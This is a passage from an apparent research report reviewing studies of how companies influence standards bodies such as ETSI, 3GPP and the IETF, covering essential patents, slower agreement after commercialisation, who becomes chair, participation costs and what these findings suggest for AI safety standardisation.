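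The same question arises with chairs, who often work for a company with a stake in the decisions they oversee. US officials have publicly expressed concern about the number of leadership posts held by people affiliated with the Chinese company Huawei. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, found that standards bodies appoint chairs primarily for their individual qualities, which counts against the idea that a large company can buy the post. But if those qualities include experience and a reputation for fairness, delegates need years of attendance to acquire them, and companies pay for most of that attendance.

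It is less clear whether a chair's employer benefits. Dokko and Rosenkopf found no significant link between holding a chair or vice-chair and either measure of influence after controlling for other factors, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. A count of patents or editors also might not reflect a chair's decision that an objection no longer blocks consensus.

### Patents as a reason to attend

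Telecom companies have an unusually strong reason to pay for committee work. A patent is "essential" to a standard if nobody can make a compliant product without infringing it. Its owner can charge every manufacturer for a licence or exchange licences with competitors. Most standards bodies ask owners to license essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but owners can still make a lot of money. According to Dokko and Rosenkopf, phone makers paid Qualcomm, a US chip and licensing company, billions of dollars after the TIA adopted a standard in 1993 that used its patents.

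European companies used to license essential patents free or very cheaply under informal agreements, until GSM, the second-generation mobile standard. Motorola used its GSM patents strategically and, with its alliance partners' help, largely kept Japanese suppliers out of the European GSM market in the early 1990s. Leiponen takes this history from a 2002 study by Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen.

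Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, examined the patents behind W-CDMA, the most successful third-generation mobile standard. They cite an estimate that licences cost a phone maker about 12 per cent of a device's wholesale value, or around 8 per cent if the maker has a reasonably strong patent portfolio of its own to trade.

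Bekkers and colleagues tested whether a patent's quality or its owner's involvement in the committees better predicted that the owner would declare it essential. They compared 752 US patents that their owners had declared essential to W-CDMA with about 9,600 patents drawn at random from the same technical classes and years. They measured quality by how often later patents cited each one, relative to the average for its year.

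They measured involvement by the number of 3GPP work items the owner supported and by the owner's voting weight in ETSI. A work item is a new feature or piece of drafting that at least four companies have to support and are expected to help complete. In 2008, ETSI voting weights ranged from one vote for a non-profit user association, which paid €2,000 a year, to 45 votes for a company with telecom turnover above €8 billion, which paid €154,720.

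| Measure | Average for patents declared essential | Average for comparison patents | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, relative to the year's average | 2.24 | 0.91 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 3GPP work items the owner supported | 16.2 | 7.3 | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| Owner's voting weight in ETSI | 27.9 | 12.0 | 0.52 to 0.96 |

The odds of a declaration rose by about a third when citations increased by one standard deviation, and became roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times as high when either measure of involvement increased by the same amount. The gap was narrowest in the models that also controlled for the owner's research spending, staff and sales, but involvement still had the larger coefficient.

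Qualcomm is an important exception. It owned 208 of the 752 patents, more than any other company, although it was not active in the committee when the committee chose the technology. Bekkers and colleagues conclude that these patents became essential because of their technical value. When they excluded Qualcomm, technical value mattered less and involvement mattered more. Apparently, a company with a strong enough invention could get it into the standard without taking an active part, while other companies depended more on participation.

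Siemens, by contrast, had backed a proposal that lost to the one ETSI chose for W-CDMA. It still declared patents essential to the standard, but these drew fewer citations than the average patent of the same year. Siemens's other patents in the field drew even fewer, so the low citation counts do not necessarily mean that Siemens was gaming the process.

The study's measure of success is a serious weakness. Owners declare their own patents essential, and ETSI does not check these claims. Members must disclose such patents, but outsiders do not have to, and a company that helped write a specification knows better which of its patents might apply. Active companies could therefore declare more patents even if they had no extra influence over the text.

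The 752 patents also provide less evidence about involvement than their number suggests, because only 50 companies owned them and every patent of a company has the same involvement score. Bekkers and colleagues accept that involvement, measured by the number of work items a company supports, may partly reflect technical ability, so they prefer voting weight as a measure of formal power. But voting weight depends on telecom revenue, and companies with a lot of telecom revenue probably have more relevant inventions too.

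Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) studied the membership of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. It found that companies that met in them were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to the same family of standards. Some citations may therefore reflect who knows whom, so part of what looks like quality may actually be involvement. Citations are also a noisy measure, which tends to make quality look less important than it is. These errors push in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger. The safest conclusion is that both quality and involvement matter. The claim that involvement matters more is plausible but much less secure.

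Company size did not seem to help. After allowing for involvement and other factors, Bekkers and colleagues found that patents were less likely to be declared essential if their owners had more employees. Companies with portfolios concentrated in a few technical fields did better. Dokko and Rosenkopf also found that larger companies had fewer projects containing their patents, other things being equal. These findings fit poorly with Weiss and Sirbu's result on the size of sponsors, but they fit Olson's theory that the size of a member's stake determines how much it will contribute. A specialist that depends on licence fees may have more at stake in one clause than a much larger conglomerate.

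Many members hardly try to influence the text. Of more than 300 firms that belonged to 3GPP in 2000, only 58 supported even one work item. Leiponen thought most members probably came to learn about new technology and where the market was heading. Counting the companies in a committee would therefore greatly overstate how many shape its standards.

The timing of patents is another way to study the link between attendance and success. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) analysed data from a large standardisation process and found that many companies used "just-in-time patenting", timing their applications to standardisation meetings. They describe such strategies as opportunistic in the subtitle of an earlier version, *Just-in-time inventions and the development of standards*.

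There can be an innocent reason for this timing. Engineers identify a problem at one meeting and solve it before the next, and their employer files a patent before they present the solution, because publishing an invention first can destroy the right to patent it in Europe. But the timing would be the same if a company filed a patent on a trivial variation and sent someone to argue for it. Timing alone can't distinguish the two, but it shows that committee work and patenting are closely connected.

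Leiponen reports preliminary results from 2004 by Gandal and colleagues, who found that activity in standards bodies led to patenting and not the other way round. This weakens the idea that companies attend simply because they already own good patents. If the finding holds, a company that can afford to attend learns what the standard will need and has a chance to patent it first. Some of its better technology would then result from attending, and a researcher who controlled for patents would underestimate the benefit of attending.

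### What carries over to safety standards

Much of this could happen in a committee that never deals with patents. The main AI companies can use an industry association to agree on a position before a meeting. Their delegates can learn over several years what others will accept, and a company can hire someone who already knows. Whether an editor who changes employers keeps the post depends on the committee's rules.

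Patents are probably a much weaker motive for work on AI safety standards. A requirement to keep records, or to test hiring software separately for each group of applicants, seldom depends on one company's invention. Vendors gain mainly from requirements that are cheap to meet, and no register tracks those gains as ETSI's database does for patents. Bekkers and colleagues expected their findings to hold for technologies whose owners claim essential patents. That would exclude most standards on risk management or human oversight.

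Rivalry may be a weak check even where companies' interests conflict. Bekkers and colleagues suggest that participants may let each other's patents through in return for the same favour. Vendors that all dislike a safety clause would not need to exchange favours to oppose it together.

Organisations other than companies hardly appear in the telecom data. Of the 353 organisations on the TIA's attendance lists, Dokko and Rosenkopf left out 106 because they were not companies or could not be identified. They identified 58 of the 106 as government agencies, other trade associations and standards bodies, consultancies and universities, whose participation was sporadic and mostly non-technical. None of the telecom studies measured whether phone users ended up worse off. Buyers probably pay part of the cost of licences, but a patented method may also give them a better phone.

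Comparisons between companies would also miss influence that benefits all vendors equally. Suppose 200 vendors want a committee to drop a testing clause, ten of them send delegates, and the committee drops it. The other 190 save just as much on testing as those ten. A statistical comparison of the 200 would find no advantage in sending delegates, even if the delegates had decided the outcome. To detect their influence, a researcher would have to compare committees whose members had different sources of funding, or trace the clause through successive drafts and see who asked for each change.

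## Statistical studies of internet standards bodies

At ETSI and 3GPP, companies hold the memberships and the votes, so it is hard to tell how much a company gains from the committee work it pays for and how much from its formal rights. At the IETF, people take part as individuals and do not vote, so companies have no formal standing. If large employers still do well there, the work they pay for is a more likely explanation than formal rights.

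### A standards body without members or votes

IETF participants customarily assume that their colleagues speak for themselves, even though many work for corporations with a keen interest in the result, according to *HTTP Cookies* (2001), a history of the standard for web cookies. The IETF has also long been averse to voting. "We reject: kings, presidents and voting," the computer scientist Dave Clark told an IETF meeting in 1992, as quoted in *A Tale of Two Layers* (Contreras 2016). Rough consensus, which replaces a vote, usually implies support from well over half of the active participants, according to Simcoe. Once the chair has declared it, the working group and then the whole IETF get a last chance to comment. A steering group of senior engineers then casts ballots to make the final decision. An approved draft becomes an RFC ("request for comments"), the IETF's name for all its published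 documents.

Most of the IETF's work happens in public, under a policy that Perkins (2024) calls "aggressive openness". *Analysing Internet Standards Data*, a guide for researchers by Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026), reports that the IETF's archive held about three million messages from almost 1,400 mailing lists by March 2026. Researchers can read every revision of a draft and see who wrote it.

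Participants' employers are hard to trace in the IETF's database. It records affiliations for only some activities, and Perkins and colleagues found 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in it. Private conversations leave no record. Perkins and colleagues therefore warn that counts of authors, messages or positions held do not directly measure influence.

### Slower agreement as companies arrived

The IETF began in 1986 as a forum mainly for academic and government researchers. Companies took more interest after 1991, when US policy stopped prohibiting commercial use of the internet. People from private organisations made up about half of participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. The average time taken to agree a standard rose from 490 days for those first submitted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those submitted in 2001.

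Simcoe tested whether the companies' arrival caused the slowdown. The June 2010 draft of the study covers 3,521 drafts that working groups received between January 1993 and December 2003. It analyses the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 became other kinds of RFC, and most of the rest expired.

For each draft, Simcoe measured the group's "suit-to-beard ratio", a joking name for the share of private-sector participants. He calculated it as the percentage of email domains on the group's mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com or .net. The average was 73 per cent.

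A simple comparison of groups would be misleading, because companies might join the groups with the hardest technical problems. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental RFCs as a control. These often come from the same groups and go through the same review, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so companies have little reason to delay them. Difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both types of document, while a fight between companies over whose technology the IETF would endorse should delay only the standards.

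Simcoe found that the gap between the two types widened as private participation rose. The size of the effect depends on the version of the study and the method:

| Version | Method | Extra days per percentage point of private participation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 draft | Range given in the introduction | 5 to 8 |
| June 2010 draft | Main comparison of standards with other RFCs | 7.8 |
| June 2010 draft | Only standards and other RFCs with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
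| June 2010 draft | Documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| June 2010 draft | Adjusted for drafts that may have changed type during review | 12.3 |
| June 2010 draft | Standards alone, with no control documents | 4.2 |

Private participation rose by about 30 percentage points, so the main estimate implies a delay of 234 days, or almost eight months. The December 2008 draft gives the delay as seven months. The abstract of the published 2012 article links the slowdown to conflicts that commercialisation created, but doesn't give a figure in days.

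The eight-month estimate is partly hypothetical because it assumes that standards would also have become faster if companies had not been fighting over them. In the main model, each extra percentage point of private participation was associated with 4.5 more days for standards and 3.3 fewer days for the other documents, which add up to 7.8 days. When standards are considered alone, they took 4.2 days longer per point, which comes to about four months. A delay of four to eight months is probably a fair reading of the 2010 draft.

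Authors could also have withdrawn a disputed draft from the standards process and published it as an informational document, which would put some disputed drafts in the control group. One protocol for looking up names on a local network went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before it was published as an informational RFC. To allow for such switches, Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "should" in the first version of each draft. These words have a formal meaning in standards, so they indicate what the authors originally intended. The estimate rose to 12.3 days, though with a wide margin of error, so the switches do not seem to have inflated the main result.

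The delays were largest for standards close to commercial products, such as applications, where companies had the most to fight over. For example, a group working on instant messaging received rival proposals from Microsoft and AOL while the two were competing over the same technology. Delays were small or absent for the routing of data, where the main protocols were already settled.

Growing complexity may also have slowed the production of standards. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) found that protocols had become more complex and that standards took longer to produce. Simcoe's control documents account for this only if they became more complex at the same rate as the standards.

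The comparison supports the prediction that companies fight harder over a text when more depends on it. An IETF endorsement has no legal force, yet participants apparently thought it was worth months of argument. A harmonised AI standard brings a presumption of conformity, so its wording could matter more to the companies it covers.

Delay is a measure of conflict, but it does not show who won. A two-year dispute might end with the largest company winning, a small rival winning, or a compromise. A fast decision is not necessarily fair either, because a group might finish quickly when one company dominates it.

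The December 2008 draft reports that standards which took longer had more impact, as measured by citations, so delay does not show that internet users were worse off. Arguing may have improved those standards, or people may argue more about standards that matter. Simcoe draws no firm conclusion about users' welfare but suggests that the IETF may have handled its commercialisation rather well.

### Who supplies the authors

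Weyrauch and Winzen's *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* (2021) examines who wrote RFCs from 1969 to 2018, using the affiliations that authors gave in them. Universities and a few research firms dominated the early years. After 1991, the number of authors grew to around a thousand a year and companies took over, led by Cisco, the US maker of network equipment. In 2018, the Chinese company Huawei became the first organisation from outside the US to supply the most authors.

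Six companies supplied more than 35 per cent of the authors in 2018, up from about a quarter in the early 1990s. The increase is less reliable than the 2018 figure because Weyrauch and Winzen chose the six companies most involved overall. Far more people wrote RFCs in later years, so this method favours companies that grew, such as Huawei, which only began to write many RFCs in the mid-2000s. Ranking the top six separately in each year would be a fairer test. Weyrauch and Winzen also found a widening gap between the best-connected participants and the typical one, but they suggest that the growth of the network may be an important cause.

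The concentration extends to meetings and official posts. Most participants at 27 meetings between 2008 and 2017 came from a few organisations, although 2,799 organisations sent someone at least once. Cisco and Huawei also supplied many of the 242 working group chairs in spring 2019, about 60 per cent of whom worked for US organisations.

A company may also act for a government. Weyrauch and Winzen tested for this, which they called "political structuring", by checking whether authors were more likely to write with people from the same country or from countries with similar political systems and incomes. The links they found were weak and inconsistent, and mostly disappeared when they left out authors at US organisations. Among the remaining authors, the odds that two people wrote together between 1991 and 2001 were about a quarter lower if they came from the same country.

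The study is fairly good evidence that engineers did not split into national blocs, but poor evidence about pressure on individual companies, because a government could tell a company what to propose without affecting whom its engineers wrote with. The study also assigned authors to the country of their employer's headquarters, so a Swede working for Huawei in Stockholm would count as Chinese. It did not test whether colleagues at the same company tended to write together, which would have been more relevant to employers' influence.

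Concentration has probably not changed dramatically since 2018. In *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) traced 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023, using drafts, RFCs, meetings and 2.3 million emails. They found that the number of organisations was stable, the number of individuals was falling, and inequality between organisations had stayed roughly the same. Weyrauch and Winzen report an increase, but the difference may come from Zhang and colleagues' broader data, since a company can write a growing share of the RFCs without sending a growing share of the emails.

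Counts of RFC authors also leave out most of the people who try to write a standard. In 2025, 8,590 people took part in the IETF and 3,112 of them wrote drafts (IETF, 2025). They submitted 3,274 drafts, while the IETF published 208 RFCs. That ratio is not a success rate, because many drafts need years or were never meant for publication. But a company's share of RFC authors still depends on both how many drafts its staff wrote and how often those drafts became RFCs. A company that supplies 10 per cent of RFC authors may have written 10 per cent of the drafts and had them published at the average rate, or written 5 per cent and had them published at twice that rate.

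### Chairs and their employers

The IETF's norm that people participate as individuals should matter most for chairs, who judge consensus. Baron and Kanevskaia found that experience matters most in the choice of chairs at both the IETF and 3GPP. They also tested whether a candidate's employer makes a difference, combining attendance records for 43,209 people with the names of 1,286 chairs.

Members of a 3GPP working group elect its chair. Candidates need a letter of support from the company they represent, and a chair and vice-chair normally cannot come from the same group of companies. At the IETF, area directors appoint working group chairs, and no rule limits how many can come from one employer.

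Baron and Kanevskaia found that working for a leading company significantly raised a person's chance of becoming a chair at the IETF, where participants are asked to give their personal views, but not at 3GPP. They conclude that asking for personal views may do little to limit companies' influence, and that explicit balance rules may work better.

This can happen even if area directors do not favour large companies. A chair's employer must give up much of a senior engineer's time, and a company with a lot at stake is more willing to do so. Its engineers may also volunteer more readily because the post helps their careers. Those who make the appointments may prefer a candidate whose employer will support the work. The study measures the combined effect of these three factors.

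The contrast between the two bodies is less certain than the effect at the IETF, because an effect can be statistically significant in one body and not in the other even when the two effects are similar in size. Baron and Kanevskaia disclose that their research centre has received money from Qualcomm and Intel, among others.

The finding matters for AI standards because experts in ISO and CEN working groups also speak in a personal capacity. If these groups resemble the IETF, that rule will not prevent the employers with the most at stake from supplying a disproportionate number of convenors.

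Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2024) found in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* that people in the middle of the IETF's hierarchy, such as working group chairs, account for a growing share of its email communication. Messages also tended to flow up the hierarchy more than down. Chairs have to answer a lot of email whatever the outcome, so this is better evidence of workload than of power. But chairing now takes more time, which makes an employer's support more valuable.

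### Outsiders who get drafts through

Simcoe's data also include some of the best evidence that people outside companies can succeed at the IETF. About 25 per cent of the drafts in the June 2010 version had at least one author with an academic (.edu) or non-profit (.org) address. Such authors contributed to 24 per cent of the published standards in the main comparison and 28 per cent of the other RFCs, so the IETF doesn't seem to have rejected their drafts unusually often.

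In Simcoe's main comparison, the gap in waiting time between standards and other documents was about five months wider for drafts with an academic or non-profit author. Slow revision by busy professors is an unlikely reason, because it should have delayed their other documents too. Simcoe suggests that outsiders have less to offer opponents. A large company can license a patent or give way in another working group in return for support, while an academic who works on one or two standards cannot. When Simcoe compared documents from the same group, the effect shrank to about three months and was no longer statistically significant.

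Many of these outsiders also had company co-authors. Academic or non-profit authors contributed to 24 per cent of the published standards and authors with .com addresses to 88 per cent, so the two groups must have overlapped on at least 12 per cent, or about half of those with an academic or non-profit author. Some outsiders may get their ideas adopted by working with a company.

The academic and non-profit authors were also not typical of the people a safety standard would protect. Most of the academics came from leading research universities, and the non-profit authors often belonged to professional societies, technical consortia and research institutes. Their success is weak evidence of how well a consumer group or a trade union would do.

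Outsiders also need busy people to read their drafts, and a well-known name helps. *Status, Quality, and Attention* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2011) measured this effect using the emails that announced new IETF drafts. When the IETF received unusually many drafts, the emails replaced some authors' names with "et al.", which hid some well-known names for reasons unrelated to the quality of the draft. The visible name accounted for up to three-quarters of the difference in publication between high-status and low-status authors. It made no difference for proposals that had already passed an initial screening and received closer scrutiny.

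This is stronger causal evidence than most of the IETF studies offer, because chance largely determined whose names readers saw. It also suggests that money could matter indirectly, because status, like the experience that chairs need, usually takes years of paid time to build. The result for screened proposals suggests that one remedy is to have somebody read every serious proposal carefully, whoever wrote it.

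Small companies can benefit from taking part in the IETF without changing a standard. *Private benefit from public good*, apparently an earlier version of a 2009 article by Waguespack and Fleming, compared US technology start-ups that took part with others that did not. Participants generally went public or were sold sooner, unless they had strong intellectual property protection. This was true even of start-ups that only monitored the work, as well as those that contributed technically or held leadership posts. Start-ups with better funding or prospects may be more likely to attend, so participation may not have caused the difference. The finding still gives companies a plausible reason to pay for attendance even if they do not expect to influence the text.

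### Open rules and paid work

This evidence may mean that the IETF's rules make little difference, since a few large employers supply a large share of the authors and many of the chairs. It could also mean that the rules work, since outsiders get drafts published and experience matters more than an employer's name. These readings are compatible because the rules let anyone with enough time participate, and large employers can pay for more of that time than anyone else.

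These studies provide much stronger evidence about who takes part than about whose proposals win. Large employers clearly supply much of the work, despite the norm that people speak for themselves. The six companies that supply 35 per cent of the authors might do so because they win arguments, or because they do tedious work that others are glad to leave to them. None of the studies compares what each participant asked for with the final text across many disputes, although the IETF's archive would make this possible for public arguments.

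The archive contains only the drafts that people had time to write. An engineer whose employer has no interest in a problem may never raise it, and researchers then have no delay to measure or rejected proposal to count.

Outsiders probably find it harder to follow and join AI standardisation than the IETF's work. At the IETF, they can read every draft and message for free, and 43 per cent of meeting registrations in 2025 were for remote attendance. To join a JTC 21 working group, an outsider must be nominated by a national body, and the public normally sees a draft only at the enquiry stage, after most of the wording is in place. A university researcher could follow an IETF dispute from the first email and join in, but would have to get onto the AI committee to find out that it was having one.

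## Surveys and interviews on costs and on loyalty to employers

Researchers have asked people who sit on standards committees, and some who stayed away, what it takes to participate and whose views committee members express. Unlike counts of authors and chairs, the answers can explain why someone attends, gives up or keeps quiet.

### The yearly cost of a seat

The IETF has no membership fee, publishes its standards for free and holds three meetings a year. In October 2025, it proposed charging $950 to $1,300 for a week in person and $270 to $390 for remote attendance, depending on how early people register (IETF, 2025). It offers waivers of the remote fee with no questions asked. Registration for the July 2026 meeting in Vienna opened at the new rates, and VAT added $190 to the cheapest week pass. Before tax, someone who books early for three meetings pays $2,850 in person or $810 remotely.

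Participants' time costs far more. In the IETF's December 2024 community survey, regular participants reported spending a median of 9 hours a week on IETF work, compared with 2 hours for people who only monitored the mailing lists (IETF, 2025). A year later, the median for regular participants was 6 hours (IETF, 2026).

*Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a study of civil society groups and JTC 21 by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the most specific estimate of how much time work on AI standards takes. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who works on the committee for the trade union confederation ETUC, said each standard takes between two and ten hours a month of meetings, reading and commenting. The work is heaviest when the committee is resolving comments. Saint-Aubin gave this estimate in 2022, before the Commission's formal request, and it may now be too low. In December 2025, the risk management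 group faced an estimated 100 hours of reading, which would take ten months at ten hours a month.

To convert hours into money, assume that an hour costs the employer $100 in salary, social contributions and overheads, and that a trip costs $2,500. An engineer's time at a large AI company may cost several times as much per hour, and a charity policy officer's perhaps half.

| Kind of participation | Hours a year | Labour at $100 an hour | Meeting fees and travel |
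|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring IETF mailing lists | 104 | $10,400 | None |
| Regular IETF work, attending remotely | 312 to 468 | $31,200 to $46,800 | $810 |
| Regular IETF work, attending in person | 312 to 468 | $31,200 to $46,800 | $10,350 |
| Editing a draft for two days a week (assumed) | 736 | $73,600 | Extra |
| Taking part in one AI standard | 24 to 120 | $2,400 to $12,000 | Extra |
| Working full time on AI standards | 1,700 | $170,000 | Extra |

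On these assumptions, a regular IETF participant who attends in person costs an employer about $42,000 to $57,000 a year, and at least three-quarters of that is labour. Meeting fees are at most 7 per cent of the total, so waiving them makes little difference to an organisation that has to pay for the participant's hours. A waiver helps unpaid participants more, because their only expenses are fees and travel. Drafting documents for two days a week would cost about seven times as much as monitoring the mailing lists.

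Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that standards take two to five years, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. Following one standard would cost $60,000 even over five years at ten hours a month, which looks affordable. Following all 35 standards that JTC 21 had in development in July 2026 would take 70 to 350 hours a month, or between half a full-time job and more than two. Saint-Aubin thought an organisation would probably need more than one full-time expert to work actively on every AI standard relevant to its mission.

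Participants may also have to pay membership fees, as ETSI's members do. Anyone who works on a draft from outside the committee also has to buy the published standards it builds on. Hadfield and Clark (2026) report in *Regulatory Markets* that they paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had published by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts. (Clark works for the AI company Anthropic.) At the same average price of about $180, the 44 standards that SC 42 had published by July 2026 would cost almost $8,000. A large company could easily afford that, but a charity could spend the same money on 80 hours of work.

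A multinational can also pay for seats in several countries. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and some said that established Big Tech companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. If a delegate spends ten hours a month on a national committee, delegates in ten countries would cost $120,000 a year in labour, less than one full-time expert. Other members could still outvote the delegate on each committee. A charity with staff in only one country would need partners in the other nine to do the same.

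### The claim of 80 hours a week

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications and itself a standards body, gives a much larger figure for companies' time. It reports that Big Tech staff "attend up to 80 hours a week", which gives them disproportionate influence over committees.

The ITU's footnote cites a page of Roberts and Ziosi's paper on which an anonymous interviewee contrasts people "spending 80 hours a week in standardisation", paid by Big Tech, with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. The page contains no measurement of working hours. The interviewee was describing other people and may have been exaggerating, since 80 hours a week is more than eleven hours a day, seven days a week. The interviewee also spoke of time spent on standardisation, which the ITU reported as attendance.

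The figure is therefore not reliable enough for a cost estimate. The contrast behind it is more believable, since someone employed full time on standards works about eight times the hours of a volunteer who manages five a week. Typical participants, at least at the IETF, do much less than the quotation or a full-time post would suggest. The median regular participant there reports six to nine hours.

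### Who cannot afford to take part

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named three groups that take too little part in developing AI standards because participating takes money and time: civil society organisations, small and medium-sized companies, and people from the Global South. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Eighteen months at five hours a week is about 390 hours, or $39,000 at the assumed rate of $100 an hour. Delegations from richer countries were larger and more active, while members from the Global South often abstained.

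Civil society representatives told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they had to attend all or nearly all meetings to have the credibility to influence a working group. They also had to start early, when little seemed to be at stake, or colleagues would disregard them later. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, said that missing a single meeting could leave an inexperienced representative confused about the proposal under discussion. Some national consumer groups missed meetings and lost their good standing under the national body's rules, and the body then disregarded their contributions. A representative who puts in half the hours may therefore have much less than half the influence.

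At a workshop in June 2022, the institute asked European civil society groups that were not involved in JTC 21 whether they could spare the time to work on one standard. Most respondents were certain they couldn't, one was unsure and none said yes. But only 25 people attended, some from outside Europe, and fewer than half answered the questions.

Eligibility rules were also an obstacle. To join JTC 21 as a liaison organisation, a group needed representatives in at least four countries that belong to CEN and CENELEC, and fewer than a quarter of those polled qualified. None met the conditions for the EU grants that support consumer, labour and environmental representatives. Some groups also weren't interested. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, asked a coalition of fifteen organisations working on AI policy how to reword vague requirements in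 the draft AI Act, but received no replies. Saint-Aubin found that national unions cared more about standards with tangible effects on workers, such as those on health and safety.

Some wealthy companies also stay out of standards work. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. These companies had no tradition of attending and little incentive to learn the procedures, because their products work without such standards, whereas internet companies need common protocols to connect their equipment. Olson's theory would predict the AI developers' absence. The companies with the most advanced models may therefore have had less influence on these standards than critics assume, though they could become more active if the Commission requests a standard for frontier models.

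Making it easier to join can also delay agreement. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. This is another reason to fund long-serving delegates rather than single visits.

### Who pays for people to attend the IETF

The IETF asks people directly who pays for them. After its November 2025 meeting in Montreal, 233 participants told the IETF their main source of funding:

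| Main source of funding | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 158 | 67.8% |
| Fee waiver | 23 | 9.9% |
| Personal funds | 14 | 6.0% |
| Grant or bursary | 14 | 6.0% |
| Own business | 11 | 4.7% |
| One or more clients | 8 | 3.4% |
| Other | 5 | 2.1% |

Employers and clients together paid for 71 per cent. Some of these employers were universities, charities or public bodies, so companies probably paid for a smaller share.

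Funding also affected how people took part. Ninety per cent of those whose employers paid were in Montreal, while 91 per cent of those with fee waivers attended remotely. Of the 38 remote participants who answered a question about attending in person, 27 said they would have done so if they could. One said they were self-funded and could not afford the registration fee. Another asked for a lower fee for people who were retired or between jobs. Remote participants can speak in the sessions, but they miss the corridor conversations, where much of the bargaining may happen.

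Employers do not always pay for participants to travel. In a survey by the IETF (2023), 27 of the 45 remote respondents said they could not get funding to travel, and one mentioned an employer's ban on the expense. The Internet Society (2014), a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF, published a survey of network operators, the companies and institutions that run the networks on which the IETF's protocols operate. Of those who responded, 82 per cent had no travel budget for IETF meetings, and 64 per cent said they did not rely on equipment vendors to represent them. That survey is old, but it suggests that a firm can depend on a standard and still leave its suppliers to write it.

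All these percentages probably understate exclusion. The Montreal survey covered only people who took part, so it missed anyone who gave up for lack of money. The IETF once surveyed people who had stayed away from a meeting, but 380 of the 439 who answered had attended in 2018 or 2019. Its annual community survey goes to about 50,000 mailing list addresses, which leaves out anyone who never subscribed. The IETF Administration LLC's *IETF Community Survey 2023* received usable responses from only 3.7 per cent of those addresses. Respondents from Asia, Africa and Latin America were more likely to name the cost of meetings as a hindrance.

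The Ada Lovelace Institute had similar trouble finding the right people. JTC 21 does not publish its members' names, and most of the experts whom the institute could identify declined an interview. It spoke to seven people, mostly based in Britain or Brussels. Three represented workers or consumers, and the others came from Huawei, the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, a technology company called Dragonfly and the University of Bath. The institute also invited anti-poverty groups and others whose members AI systems might affect, but most of those unfamiliar with technology policy did not reply or felt unqualified to take part. (The study's funding came from a research centre that the University of Notre Dame runs with IBM, and its lead author belonged to ETUC's AI taskforce.)

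Roberts and Ziosi's sample is much larger and includes people who write standards, use them, or work for rival organisations. They chose interviewees for variety, so a view that several people held is worth taking seriously, but the proportion who held it is a poor guide to how common it is among experts in general. The interviews focused on whether standards could make language models fairer, and participation was only one theme.

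### Whose views participants express

Many IETF participants doubt that their colleagues speak for themselves. In the 2025 community survey, the statement that working group participants contribute as individuals and not as representatives of their employer scored 3.39 out of 5. This was the lowest score for any statement about working groups for the fourth year running. By the IETF's rule of thumb, a score below 3.50 is poor, though 3.39 is slightly above the midpoint. Almost 64 per cent of respondents were corporate employees.

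In the same survey, 241 people answered a new open question, and the IETF identified "corporate capture and loss of individual voice" as one of five themes in their comments. Former leaders in particular raised it. They have seen more of the process than most people and no longer have a post to protect, but they may be comparing the present with a past they remember as better. People with a complaint are more likely to fill in a comment box, so the comments show that the concern exists but not how common it is.

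Participants describe their own motives differently. In the 2023 survey, they rated personal interest and development as much more important reasons for taking part than business or their employer's goals. People may flatter themselves in such answers and judge colleagues more harshly. Both descriptions could also be accurate, because an engineer may attend out of interest in the technology and still defend the employer's position on the few questions that affect its revenue. In the telecom committees that Dokko and Rosenkopf studied, delegates privately admitted to doing this.

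Loyalty to an employer also does not prevent agreement. Respondents to the 2025 survey rated working groups 4.10 for reaching decisions by rough consensus and 3.93 for dealing with all reasonable technical concerns. They may think company representatives bargain openly and fairly, but most of them had chosen to stay in the process they were rating.

The surveys are weakest on loyalty to employers, the most important question here. APNIC's *The results of the first IETF Community Survey* (2021), a commentary from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, noted that the survey had no question about whether participants were obliged to advocate their employers' interests. The responses suggested that people used their freedom at work, and possibly their choice of employer, to make room for the IETF. An engineer might therefore support a protocol first and later look for a company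 that will pay for work on it. The engineer and the employer would then agree without any pressure, and a survey that found this agreement could not show which had chosen the other.

A better survey would ask delegates whether they had ever argued for a position they thought was wrong, and what they expected to happen if they refused. It would have to be anonymous, and it would still miss people whose employers had stopped sending them.

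Some obstacles come more from habits than from employers. Corinne Cath, who did fieldwork at the IETF, argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that its informal culture shuts out people its open rules would admit. The IETF's surveys partly support this. Women made up less than 10 per cent of regular participants in 2025, and in earlier years they were less likely than men to say the community treated them the same as everyone else. In the 2024 survey, respondents felt they needed 15 to 20 years to understand the IETF's processes well. Few people can spend that long learning unwritten customs unless their work pays for it, so an informal culture may increase the advantage of experienced, employer-funded participants, even if nobody intends this.

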